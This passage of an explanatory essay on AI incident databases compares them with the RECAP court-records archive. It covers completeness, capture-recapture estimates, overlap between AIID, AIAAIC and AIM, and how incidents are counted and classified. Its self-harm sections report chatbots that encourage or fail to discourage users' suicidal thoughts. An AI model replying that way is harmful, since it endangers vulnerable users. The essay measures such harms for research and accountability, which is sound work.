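The ban on sharing records obtained under a fee exemption makes the selection worse. The judiciary added it to the fee schedule in September 2006, though exempt users may still quote from the records in scholarly work. In 2009 the New Mexico bankruptcy court posted the judiciary's first official reaction to RECAP. According to Free Law Project's *A Note on RECAP's Commitment to Privacy* (2009), the court accepted that using the extension was lawful, except possibly for people with a fee exemption. The federal trial court in Massachusetts tells exempt users on its filing page that they must not use RECAP.

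Other courts have discouraged lawyers from sharing more generally. LawNext (2018), a news site about legal technology, reported on court notices about services that collect filings, including RECAP. The courts advised lawyers to check whether adding an outside service's email address to a case would breach their duty of confidentiality. The concern is reasonable, because a lawyer in a case can open sealed filings that the public cannot. If someone logs in with a lawyer's filing account, the RECAP extension shows one button for buying the document privately and another for sharing it, and it will not upload a document that carries a warning of restricted access.

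The archive has lost documents because of the rule on exemptions. Free Law Project once collected court records for a researcher who had a fee waiver, and Techdirt's *Nonprofit Forced To Delete Thousands Of Court Documents* reports that it then had to delete them. Exempt users are likely to read files that paying customers ignore, such as those of prisoners or people in debt. The public pays for this access through the exemption, but the next reader has to obtain the files again.

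### Who does the work at the AI Incident Database

Contributors to the AI Incident Database (AIID) have to make a special effort. They must find a news story and search the database for the same event under several possible names. The submission form can fetch the article automatically, but Atherton and McGregor tell contributors to treat the result as a draft and compare it with the source. Contributors also have to remove advertisements and menus and work out when the event happened, which may be months before the article came out. An editor then writes the entry and chooses its labels from a list shared by the whole database.

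The AIID website publishes a leaderboard of submitters:

| | Daniel Atherton | Anonymous | Khoa Lam |
|---|---|---|---|
| New incidents | 902 | 156 | 93 |
| Reports added to existing incidents | 1,011 | 244 | 230 |
| All reports | 3,336 | 934 | 417 |

Atherton, the lead editor, has supplied about half of the collection on either count, and Lam has also worked for the database as a data editor. "Anonymous" presumably covers many people, some of whom may be regular contributors who did not give a name. The AI Incident Database also thanks a handful of volunteers, including researchers who have worked at Google and Microsoft, for contributing large numbers of incidents. Even so, the public supplies a minority of the entries, and the collection would grow far more slowly if Atherton stopped.

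His workload is growing too. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed a collection of just over 750 incidents. Two years later the incident numbers had passed 1,690, and the site still listed two incident editors. Teams at Georgetown University and the University of California, Irvine have collected many more incidents that no one has entered yet. Recruiting more people to find stories would add to this backlog unless the database also recruited more editors.

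RECAP avoids the editing bottleneck because courts already assign case and docket numbers, which let software file each copy in the right place without interpreting its text. RECAP still has problems when this information is missing or inconsistent. It cannot show a brief until somebody has contributed the docket, and it sometimes creates several copies of a criminal case because PACER can give one case several numbers. News articles about chatbots don't come with incident numbers, so somebody has to decide what happened and whether the database already includes it.

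The two projects also reward their contributors differently. RECAP users save money from the first day and can set more free alerts than people without the extension. AIID contributors get a place on the leaderboard and the satisfaction of helping. That has been enough for a few committed people, but PACER Drainage relied on similar goodwill and failed.

### AI harm evidence that ordinary work leaves behind

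Some evidence of AI harm could still reach a database the way briefs reach RECAP, as a by-product of work people do for other reasons. The table lists the most likely kinds.

| Evidence | Who produces it | What software could copy | What an editor must still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court orders about invented citations | Judges ruling on a case | The full order, free if the clerk marks it as an opinion | Whether AI caused the errors |
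| Lawsuits over AI products | The injured person's lawyers | The complaint, once someone buys it or forwards the notice | How to describe claims that nobody has proved |
| Recalls and regulators' notices | Companies and agencies | The full notice | Whether it concerns a new event |
| News stories | Reporters | The link and headline, since the publisher usually owns the text | Whether other stories describe the same event |
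| Chatbot conversations | The chatbot's users | The conversation, if the user agrees | Whether harm followed |
| Companies' fault reports and customer complaints | Their staff | Nothing, unless the company agrees | Whether anyone outside the company can check it |

Court orders are the easiest place to start because most of the tools already exist. An AIID editor could set a RECAP search alert for phrases judges use about fabricated citations and receive each match by email. Atherton and McGregor already prefer a court filing or regulator's notice as the first source for an entry when the public can get and understand it. The Lindell brief entered the database because reporters wrote about a celebrity's lawyers. An alert would be more likely than news coverage to find the same mistake by an unknown lawyer in a small case, provided the judge noticed it and wrote an order.

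An editor who relied on alerts would replace one bias with another. The database would fill with lawyers' mistakes, because courts record and publish so much of what goes wrong in front of them. A landlord's software that wrongly rejects a tenant, or a hospital's faulty triage tool, may leave no public document at all. A comparison of incident counts in law and medicine would then mainly reflect how many public documents each field produces.

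Conversations with chatbots are both more promising and more dangerous to collect. More than a billion people use AI, and the software keeps a written record, so an injured user often already has the best evidence. A browser extension with a button for sharing one conversation would take seconds to use, but it should never upload by default. RECAP can do so because a PACER document is normally public before anyone buys it, whereas a chatbot conversation may contain a person's medical history or someone else's secrets. A better model is the choice RECAP gives lawyers, who can see sealed files. The extension would also attract a narrower group than RECAP does, since people would have to recognise that the chatbot had harmed them and be willing to let strangers read about it.

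## When a record of AI harms is complete

News stories and court orders each reveal some kinds of AI harm more often than others. Readers can't judge how much a database misses unless they know what it should contain.

A record's completeness is the share of cases within its stated scope that it includes. Suppose a city keeps a register of driverless taxi crashes. If 200 such crashes happened last year and the register includes 180 of them, it is 90% complete for that year.

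Broadening what a record claims to cover can make it less complete. If the city extended the register to all cars with driver assistance, and those cars had 1,000 crashes, the same 180 entries would make it only 18% complete. A nearly complete record can also be unrepresentative, with some kinds of event making up more or less than their proper share. If the 20 missing taxi crashes all happened at night, the register makes night driving look safer than it is. A random sample of 50 crashes would be much less complete but probably more representative.

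Timeliness is how soon an event gets into the record. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged three AI databases and compared the date when a harm began with the date under which a database lists it. For incidents with both dates, the listed date was a median of 117 days later, and for a quarter of them it was at least 485 days later. The count for a recent month will therefore keep growing for a year or more, so a drop at the end of a chart may only mean that the reports have not arrived yet.

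A record can also include every incident but too little detail about each one. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that public databases usually lack the sensitive details of a failure. For an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, these details include its written reasoning and browser history. Without them, an investigator may be able to establish that an agent leaked a customer's data but not why.

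It is often hard to tell what an AI database claims to cover. AIAAIC's definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, requires an event that "becomes public", so AIAAIC can be complete without harms that stay secret. AIID's definition requires somebody to allege a harm. But McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, calls AIID a "comprehensive repository of real-world harms associated with AI", which is a much larger claim. AIID could be a fairly complete list of harms reported in English-language news and still include only a tiny fraction of all the harms AI causes.

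### How to spot a missing court filing

Court clerks number every filing as it arrives, so a collector can tell how many are missing. Coomer's docket had reached 413 by March 2026, so someone with 380 of the documents would know the collection was 92% complete and could list the 33 missing numbers. RECAP favours filings that somebody thought worth buying, and anyone can measure this bias by comparing its holdings with the dockets. Courts number cases in order too, so a list of Colorado's civil cases from 2022 that skips from 01128 to 01130 is missing Coomer's.

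Gaps in the incident numbers in the AI Incident Database (AIID) don't reveal unreported harms, because an editor assigns a number only after accepting a report. A gap usually comes from a merged duplicate.

Even the courts' numbering covers only what people file. If a judge seals a document, the docket usually still lists its number with a vague description. If a judge seals a whole case, the public may find no docket, only an unexplained gap in the case numbers. People who settle a dispute before suing leave no court file. If they settle afterwards, the docket ends with a dismissal and often omits the amount paid. Many companies require customers or employees to take disputes to arbitration, a private hearing in front of someone who is not a judge. Arbitration reaches the courts only if one side asks a judge to step in, for example to enforce the result.

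Disputes about AI can also end in settlement. McGregor mentions the settlement that Character.AI, which makes chatbots with invented personalities, reached over a teenager's suicide. The complaint in a case like that is public, but after a settlement no jury decides whether its allegations are true.

### Six filters between a harm and an entry

No one assigns a case number when an AI system harms someone. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter a database, and they argue that the biases at each stage multiply.

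The table compares two kinds of harm, starting with 1,000 of each and using invented pass rates to show the arithmetic. In the first, a driverless car kills a pedestrian in an American city. In the second, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people who live in certain postcodes. Mengesha and colleagues give the second as an example of a harm that databases are likely to miss.

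| Filter | What has to happen | Fatal crash | Left | Biased credit score | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices the harm | 100% | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| Attribution | Somebody connects it with AI | 95% | 950 | 20% | 60 |
| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and it survives | 100% | 950 | 50% | 30 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 95% | 903 | 10% | 3 |
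| Capture | The database picks up the report | 95% | 857 | 40% | 1.2 |
| Scope | The event fits the database's definition | 100% | 857 | 90% | 1.1 |

A crash easily enters a record of AI harms because the police attend, a regulator investigates and reporters write about it. Unfair lending by an AI model is easier to miss. A rejected borrower cannot see the pattern from one refusal, and borrowers who suspect unfair treatment may blame the bank's staff or their own income rather than the model. The bank may delete the old scores when it replaces the model, and an employee who notices the problem has little reason to call a journalist. If a local newspaper reports it in another language, contributors who read mostly English may never see the story.

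Suppose there are 10,000 biased scores for every 1,000 fatal crashes. The database would list 857 of the crashes and 11 of the biased scores, so a reader who counted entries would conclude that crashes were nearly eighty times as common.

The editors control only the last two filters. If neither filter lost any cases, the database would have three entries on biased scores instead of one. If a law requiring banks to tell applicants when a model had scored them raised the attribution rate from 20% to 80%, the database would have about four, without any change by the editors. The exact numbers depend on the invented rates, but for hidden harms most of the loss probably happens before an editor could do anything about it.

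The model is a simplification because the six rates can rise together. A single newspaper investigation can detect a harm, trace it to an AI system and disclose it, and the story may lead other people to recognise what happened to them.

There are few real figures for the share of AI harms that are detected, or for the share of detected harms that reach a public record. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Engineers were watching those services, and the figure excludes problems that neither people nor monitors noticed. Mengesha and colleagues found that AIID's named submissions came from 123 contributors. Most send in stories they happen to read, though some set up alerts or search in other languages.

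### Comparing the databases

Several researchers have counted the same kind of incident in more than one database. The results differ enormously.

| Subject | AIID | AIAAIC | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to children (Jiao and colleagues) | 47 | 141 | 1,143 |
| Harm to workers (Ledford) | 57 | – | 600 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, individual US cases, 2024–25 (Mengesha and colleagues) | 8 | – | 4 |

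The first row comes from *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have, and counted each one under a single database. They kept an incident only if the report had enough detail to classify both the harm and the failure behind it. Even so, in 112 of the remaining cases the reporting had too little detail to classify the harm to the child. They warn that selective reporting and uneven coverage of countries affect their data. They present their totals as patterns in public reporting, which can't show how often AI harms children.

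The second row comes from Ledford's *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (2025). Ledford searched both databases on 1 August 2024. AIM had a label for workers, which returned 600 incidents in the United States since the start of 2023. AIID had no such label, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents for seven terms, including "hiring" and "worker death", then read the matches and kept 57.

The difference is smaller than it looks, because AIM had marked 35% of its 600 incidents as future threats, and its label also covered engineers at AI companies. AIM's worker incidents clustered in entertainment, where the Hollywood strikes had attracted heavy coverage. Ledford's search also showed that relevant entries can be hard to find, and an entry nobody can find is little more useful than a missing one. Searching for "scheduling" returned only six incidents, all relevant, while "compensation"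 returned 33, two-thirds of them irrelevant.

In the third row, the smaller database had more individual cases. Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in which a chatbot encouraged an American user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. AIM had 85 matching entries and AIID had 14, but after the researchers set aside duplicates and general articles about the problem, AIM had four individual cases and AIID had eight. The numbers are tiny, but they are a good reason not to treat the longest list as the most complete.

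Mengesha and colleagues also estimated how often chatbots reply badly in such conversations. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had also reported how often its models gave undesirable replies in difficult test conversations of this kind. The researchers assumed that other chatbots and their users were similar. In January 2024 about 34 million Americans used chatbots each week, so about 51,000 of them had such a conversation. At a failure rate of 60%, roughly 31,000 got a bad reply. Repeating the calculation for each month gave 2.4 million such conversations with bad replies in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

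The estimate is probably too high, because it applies failure rates from deliberately difficult tests to ordinary conversations. Even if it were a hundred times too high, there would still be about 8,000 bad replies for each of AIID's eight cases. Most of those replies probably led to no known injury, so AIID may be much more complete for deaths than for bad replies, though nobody seems to have measured this.

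The missing harms might appear in company documents. Companies with shares on US markets must use their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission to warn investors about material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues sorted incidents from AIID, AIAAIC and AIM into 24 types of risk, then checked whether the company involved had warned of that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Language models did most of the sorting, and on a test of 100 incidents their labels closely matched a person's.

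The researchers had filings from both before and after 1,901 of the incidents. For 950 of these, the company had not mentioned the type of risk either before or after the incident. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as a car's software malfunctioning, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The companies themselves reported just 33 of the incidents. McGregor attributes companies' reluctance partly to lawsuits, since a victim's lawyers may be able to demand a candid internal account of a harm. Because the researchers started from the databases' entries, they could not find a harm that all three databases had missed, but their results suggest that investor filings would be a poor place to look for one.

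The study also gives the best available idea of how far the databases overlap. After merging records of the same event, the researchers had 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872, and the other 6,129 came only from AIM. AIID had issued about 1,700 incident numbers by then, less than a fifth of the merged total, so AIAAIC must have contributed more than a thousand incidents that AIID lacked. AIID's true share is probably higher than a fifth, because AIM sometimes splits one event into several entries and the researchers kept records separate when they were unsure. The totals do not show how many incidents appeared on more than one list, which is needed to estimate how many all of them missed.

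### Estimating the harms on no list

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method works with two lists of incidents. Suppose list A has 300 incidents, list B has 200, and 60 are on both.

1. List A has 60 of the 200 incidents on list B, or 30%.
2. If list B is a fair sample of all incidents, list A should have about 30% of all incidents too.
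3. List A has 300 incidents, and 300 is 30% of 1,000, so about 1,000 incidents happened.

The short form is 300 × 200 ÷ 60. The two lists together have 440 different incidents, which leaves about 560 on neither.

The second step fails if an incident on one list was more likely than other incidents to be on the other list. AI databases have this problem because they use much the same news. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes both AIID and AIAAIC as collections built mainly from news and trade media. Paeth and colleagues, who include AIID's editors, wrote that AIM and AIAAIC index "similar public reports". In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues represented each of 9,705 entries from the three databases with a media article. AIAAIC also submits incidents to AIID, and the *Kaleidoscope Academic Conference Proceedings 2024* (2024) list it among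 AIID's biggest submitters, with 25 incidents.

Suppose that 2,000 incidents happened, and that the press covered 400 of them heavily and barely covered the other 1,600.

| | Heavily covered | Barely noticed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| On list A | 180 (45%) | 120 (7.5%) | 300 |
| On list B | 120 (30%) | 80 (5%) | 200 |
| On both | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Two-list estimate | 400 | 1,600 | 1,000 |

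The lists have the same totals as before, so the method again gives an estimate of 1,000, half the true number. Heavily covered incidents make up nearly all the overlap, which makes the lists look much more thorough than they are.

Making a separate estimate for each column gives the right answer. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses a version of this method. It divides fatal incidents into groups and uses several reporting systems to estimate how many went unrecorded in each group. An analyst of AI harms could group incidents by country or by the number of articles about them. But no grouping helps with harms that had no chance of reaching either list. If another 3,000 harms had never made the news, both lists would be unchanged.

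The estimate can also come out too high. If the person comparing the lists missed 20 of the 60 shared incidents because the two databases described them differently, the estimate would rise to 1,500. Shared news sources are probably the bigger problem for AI databases, because those sources leave out whole categories of harm. An estimate from any two of the databases is best read as a rough minimum.

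Uneven gaps in a record can distort comparisons as well as totals. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) applied the method to lists of US military personnel with ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves, around the time of the 1991 Gulf War. Among known cases, the yearly rate was 0.57 per 100,000 for people who went to the Gulf and 0.38 for those who did not, so the first rate was 50% higher. After an allowance for unlisted cases, the rates were 0.76 and 0.44, a difference of 73%, because the lists had missed a larger share of the cases among people who went. Counts of AI harms in two countries could mislead in the same way if one country's press reports a larger share of them.

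A second list would be more useful if it came from sources reporters rarely check, such as court dockets or hospital safety reports. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that the monitor's entries are probably only a subset of all incidents, and mentions a plan to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. If the OECD labels those entries by source, researchers could use them to estimate how many incidents the news misses.

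### Should a database aim to be complete?

The main argument for trying to make a record complete is that people repeat mistakes they have never heard of. Aviation investigators study obscure failures because a minor fault on one flight may bring down another. An editor can't know which small incidents will matter. Missing entries also weaken other people's estimates, since Mengesha and colleagues use the number of recorded harms as a minimum for the true number.

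Editors who aim for completeness have no way to measure it and can only count entries. The easiest way to raise that count is to add more incidents like those already in the database, which does nothing for the credit applicants in the example above.

Trying to make a database more complete can also make it worse at showing change over time, which is its best use. If a database records 10% of a certain harm each year and the number of harms rises from 1,000 to 1,500, its entries rise from 100 to 150. That 50% increase is correct even though both counts are far too low. If the editors meanwhile improve their methods and record 20%, the entries rise from 100 to 300 and the harm seems to have tripled.

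Mengesha and colleagues make the general point that a stable bias largely cancels out when an analyst compares two periods, as long as the measurement method stays the same. News coverage of AI changes over time, so a database that relies on it will drift even if its editors' methods don't change. Editors can at least avoid adding to the drift, or record the date of each change in their methods so that analysts can allow for it.

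An honest account of a general database's limits is more useful than a promise to be comprehensive. The account should first define a scope that outsiders can check, such as "harms reported by at least one English-language news outlet". It should also quantify the biases that Atherton and McGregor warn about, for example by giving the share of entries from each country and language.

Editors could also number each submission when it arrives, as court clerks do with filings. The submission would keep its number permanently, with a note that the editor had added it to an incident, found it to be a duplicate, or rejected it for a stated reason. AIID's website already has a page for its submission queue. A permanent log would let outsiders check whether editors reject some kinds of harm more often than others, which they cannot do from the accepted entries alone. Keeping the log would take editors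 a little time on every submission, and they are already short of time. They would also have to leave out the text of rejected accusations, some of which may be false and name real people.

Completeness is still a sensible goal for a narrow subject that has a full list to check against. Court orders about invented citations are the best candidate. AIID could promise to cover every such order that a federal court publishes as an opinion. An auditor could search the published opinions, draw 100 of these orders at random and look for each one in the database. If the database had 35 of them, AIID would be about 35% complete on that subject, plus or minus nine percentage points, and its editors could start by reading the 65 missing orders.

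## What counts as one incident

An auditor who checks court orders against the AI Incident Database (AIID) has to decide how many incidents the orders describe. Suppose a judge fines a lawyer over invented citations, and a month later another judge fines the same lawyer over a different brief. An editor could reasonably create one entry or two, so the database's total depends on that choice.

Courts decide what counts as one case when the clerk gives a new complaint its case number. Coomer sued three defendants over several statements, but this was one case because his lawyers put everything in one complaint. Nobody files AI incidents, so an editor reads what reporters wrote and decides where one event stops and another begins.

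### Incidents, reports, variants and issues

At first AIID listed only incidents. By 2022 its editors had a backlog of submissions that described real dangers but no harmful event. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed a separate category for these submissions and another for failures that happen repeatedly. They borrowed the first idea from the catalogue that security engineers use for software flaws, which separates a weakness in a program from an event in which the weakness exposes someone's data. The current definitions, from Atherton and McGregor's guide, are close to the 2022 proposals.

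| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Report | One source document | KDVR's story about the Lindell brief |
| Incident | A specific event or traceable episode of alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part | The filing of the brief, entry 1145 |
| Variant | A separate event with the same system, much the same cause and much the same harm as a known incident | Another filing with invented citations from the same chatbot |
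| Issue | An alleged harm that has not happened yet, or that nobody has detected | A test in which a chatbot invents citations |

A later lawsuit, recall or fine is normally part of the original incident. If a driverless taxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator investigates months later, the editor adds the regulator's notice to the existing entry. Judge Wang's fines therefore belong to entry 1145.

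Variants were meant to save editors' time, but the definition is narrow. Atherton and McGregor say that if the system behind either event is unknown, it is usually safer to link the two as related incidents. Nobody has publicly named the program behind the Lindell brief, so a similar brief from another firm would probably get its own incident number. On a strict reading, editors would count a hundred bad briefs from unidentified chatbots as a hundred incidents, but a hundred from one known chatbot as one incident and 99 variants. Editors may depart from the rule, and probably would for briefs in different courts.

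### Four hard cases

Suppose a hundred welfare offices use the same fraud-detection model, and it wrongly accuses 20 people at each. That could be one incident (the model), 100 (the offices) or 2,000 (the people). Under AIID's rules, the first office to make the news would be recorded as an incident and the others as variants of it, but an editor may create separate incidents where combining them would hide differences in actors, places or responses. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such cases among the field's open problems. In practice, the count often depends on the source. Paeth and colleagues found that reports often group crashes of the same car model without enough detail to separate them. AIID's entry 711, for example, concerns a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents.

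Counting court cases would be no better as a measure of harm here, because the same 2,000 people could be covered by one class action or file 2,000 separate suits. But a reader can at least look up what each case covers.

The 2022 paper describes a harder case. AIID had received at least nine reports about facial recognition that Israeli forces used at Palestinian checkpoints, and none identified a Palestinian whom the system had mistaken for someone else. The editors could have treated the surveillance itself as the harm, but Palestinians might object just as much to a checkpoint run entirely by people, in which case the harm would not depend on AI. McGregor and colleagues suggested listing the reports as issues until someone documented a mistake. That mistake would be the incident, and later ones would be variants of it. This rule is workable for editors, but it keeps objections to the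 surveillance itself out of the incident count.

The 2022 proposal would have grouped thousands of fake images from one generator under the first similar incident. Under the current guide, a coordinated operation is one incident if it has the same actors, tools, targets and purpose, and editors should not create an entry for every image or post. But part of a campaign can have its own entry if it has, for example, a known victim and date. AIID has entries for Russian disinformation campaigns and a separate one for a fake video of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. The same article can support both kinds of entry, so adding up the entries may count some harm twice.

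Some harms have no clear start or end. In the Netherlands, tax authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues could not establish when the faulty part of the algorithm came into use, and it is hard to say when the harm to a separated family ends. It is also unclear whether each family counts as a separate incident. AIID has one entry for all of them.

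AIID needs a date for each entry, so the guide gives editors a list to work down until they find one they can support:

1. the harmful event
2. the first harm in a continuing episode
3. the earliest event in a connected series
4. a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation
5. the first public report of the harm
6. the publication date of the article that opened the entry

From the fourth step on, the date shows when somebody acted on the harm or wrote about it. If a biased hiring tool ran from 2018 and the only firm date is a lawsuit in 2024, a chart will place the harm in 2024. Allmendinger and colleagues found a starting date for only 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents, and they recorded dates known only to the year as 1 January.

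A scammer imitates a relative's voice with AI, and the victim is about to send money when a bank employee steps in. AIID counts this near miss as an incident because someone outside the system prevented the loss. It adds one to the total, just as a successful scam would. AIM would class it as a hazard at most. When Mengesha and colleagues checked AIM, it had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so more than a third of its headline total was for harm that had not happened.

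Paeth and colleagues also describe harm spread so widely that no single victim stands out. In entry 348, YouTube allegedly recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any one viewer was harmed, though the effect on public debate may have been large. AIID counts this as one incident too.

### Six times as many entries

Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm also shows how much a trend depends on the unit counted. The study found more individual cases in AIID than in AIM. A language model picked out the AIID entries that matched the subject and estimated the minimum and maximum number of harms in each, and the researchers added up the estimates.

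| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Individual cases among them | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| Harms estimated from those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10 times |
| Individual cases in AIM | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with bad replies | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

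The 12 entries for 2025 included six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three broader stories. Two of the broader stories account for almost all of the 10,014 to 110,025 harms. One was about chatbot characters designed to promote harm, including suicide, and the other was an OpenAI statement on how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking. Many of those users may have received a helpful reply, so the harm count probably includes some people who were only at risk.

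AIM's jump has a different cause. Its software groups articles in a four-day window, so a follow-up story a week later can become a new entry, and lawsuits over one death can produce such stories for years. Counting articles would also count the same incident more than once. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 565 reports for 75 driverless-car incidents in AIID, or seven to eight each, roughly double the average for the whole database.

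*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which describes a register of failures by AI agents, cites NASA's older, voluntary system for reporting aviation safety problems. NASA combines several reports of one event into a single incident and warns users that the results cannot show how often such events happen or whether they are becoming more common.

### Choosing the unit before counting

Mengesha and colleagues recommend writing a "monitoring question" before anyone opens a database. It has four parts, and for self-harm they filled them in like this:

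| Part | In the self-harm study |
|---|---|
| Subject: who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
| Opportunity: what exposes them to harm | The user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event: the harm to count | The chatbot encourages the thoughts or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | Each calendar year |

The unit here is a conversation, so a warning from a psychologists' association no longer counts as an event, and a person who has five such conversations counts five times. Another researcher could instead count deaths among teenagers. Readers could see that the number would be very different because it would answer a different question.

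The next step is to estimate harm separately from exposure, the number of chances for harm to happen. The researchers estimated about 4 million conversations of this kind in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Bad replies grew more slowly, so their share of the conversations fell from 60% to about 33%. The two trends together place a harm in one of four groups:

| | Harm per use is falling | Harm per use is rising |
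|---|---|---|
| **Use is growing** | Mitigating: monitor closely | Escalating: act urgently |
| **Use is shrinking** | Receding: continue as before | Concentrating: protect the people still affected |

The study's final classification was "Mitigating", with medium confidence. Because the estimates were rough, the researchers ran a simulation that varied them at random. It gave "Mitigating" a weight of 58.6% and "Escalating" 9.8%, and the remaining 31.6% was unclassifiable. The label alone can mislead readers, since 1.6 million more conversations went badly in 2025 than in 2024.

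The estimated improvement also comes almost directly from one company's figures. The researchers used OpenAI's tests to estimate that chatbots gave bad replies in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. Over the same period, OpenAI's share of users fell from about 80% to 60%. If other companies' chatbots did not improve as quickly, the rate of bad replies fell less than the researchers estimated.

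The method gives a firmer answer where a regulator has already defined the unit. US rules require companies to report driverless-car crashes that meet set conditions, such as an airbag going off. The regulator recorded 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, and the simulation gave "Mitigating" a weight of 91%. These records can still include the same crash more than once if two companies report it. But the regulator recorded about 90 crashes every two months in 2024, while Abraham and colleagues found 75 driverless-car incidents in AIID for a period of more than ten years.

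### Numbers that survive a correction

Editors sometimes learn that two recorded incidents were the same incident, or that one record combined two. A court case keeps the same number while the parties argue, and researchers can cite it years later. An incident number also has to stay useful after an editor changes which events it covers.

McGregor and colleagues designed an identifier that gives the organisation that assigned the number, then the incident and, if needed, the variant. The Lindell brief would be AIID:1145, and its second variant would be AIID:1145.2. If Japan set up its own database, it could also have an incident 1145 without confusion.

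Merging two incident records is fairly easy. AIID redirects the retired number to the surviving one, so old citations still lead to the right event. Splitting a record is harder, because an article that cited the old number may have meant either half. The safest approach is probably to keep the old number for the wider episode, give the smaller event a new one and link them, much as AIID already does for campaigns. Editors would also need to date and explain the change. Atherton and McGregor ask for a note when a boundary decision is not obvious, and advise researchers to record the day they downloaded the data.

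Merging across databases takes much more work, because their entries share no ID numbers. Popchanovska and colleagues kept all 9,705 entries from AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, and warned that some events appear more than once. Allmendinger and colleagues merged duplicates and removed AIM entries without actual harm, which left them with fewer incidents even though their data ran at least five months later. If AIM listed the matching AIID number where one exists, much of that merging would be a simple lookup.

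Software can help match reports to incidents. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) uses software to link a new report to similar incidents already in AIID. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) groups news stories without an editor. It first filters out general discussion by keeping only stories that identify an actor, a type of event, an AI system, and a time or place. For each story it finds the 150 most similar by full text and the 150 most similar by extracted facts, then a second model classifies whether each pair describes the same event. The training data came from AIID and AIAAIC, so the software learned from boundaries that human editors drew. It assigns each story to exactly one incident, so it cannot follow AIID's practice of using one article for both a campaign and an event within it.

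The U.S. Senate's *Open Courts Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senators John Kennedy and Ron Wyden introduced in June, would give every federal order, opinion and decision a "neutral citation" that does not depend on a commercial publisher's volumes. The citation would consist of the year, an abbreviated court name and a serial number. Judge Wang's March 2026 order is now document 413 in case 1:22-cv-01129, and under the bill a similar order might be cited as, for example, 2026 DCO 950. The bill also requires permanent, predictable web links to documents. Briefs and complaints would get links but no neutral citation, so the bill would not give a neutral citation to the brief that started entry 1145.

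The court abbreviation serves the same purpose as the organisation's name in McGregor and colleagues' identifier. But a neutral citation identifies a document, which later discoveries can't split in two, whereas an incident is an editor's interpretation of documents. A researcher who needs a count that others can reproduce should therefore cite the reports as well as the incident number, as Atherton and McGregor recommend. Readers can then see which evidence the researcher counted even if an editor later redraws the incident's boundaries.

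### Several classifications for one event

Researchers also disagree about how to classify incidents. AIID supports several classification schemes at once, since reasonable people may classify the same event differently.

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Incidents classified |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | The harm: physical injury, financial loss, violation of rights and so on | 214 in 2024 |
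| GMF (Goals, Methods, and Failures) | What the system was for, how it worked and what went wrong technically | 188 in 2024 |
| MIT's two schemes | Who or what caused the harm and when, and 24 types of risk | All 1,200 in an October 2025 copy, by software |

For the Lindell brief, a CSET annotator would ask who lost what, while a GMF annotator would ask why the program invented cases. Both answers can be right. Sidhu and colleagues point out that different classifications can coexist because they answer different questions, whereas conflicting definitions of an incident cause trouble because they determine what a company must report.

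Each scheme has its own gaps. GMF is a poor fit when a scammer makes a fake video with a tool that works as intended, because there is no technical failure to classify. Under the CSET scheme, two people classify each incident independently and others review their work, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page. Paeth and colleagues found that better instructions reduced but did not eliminate disagreement between annotators, partly because people bring different experiences to questions like whether an insult caused harm. GMF annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential", so researchers can exclude the uncertain ones.

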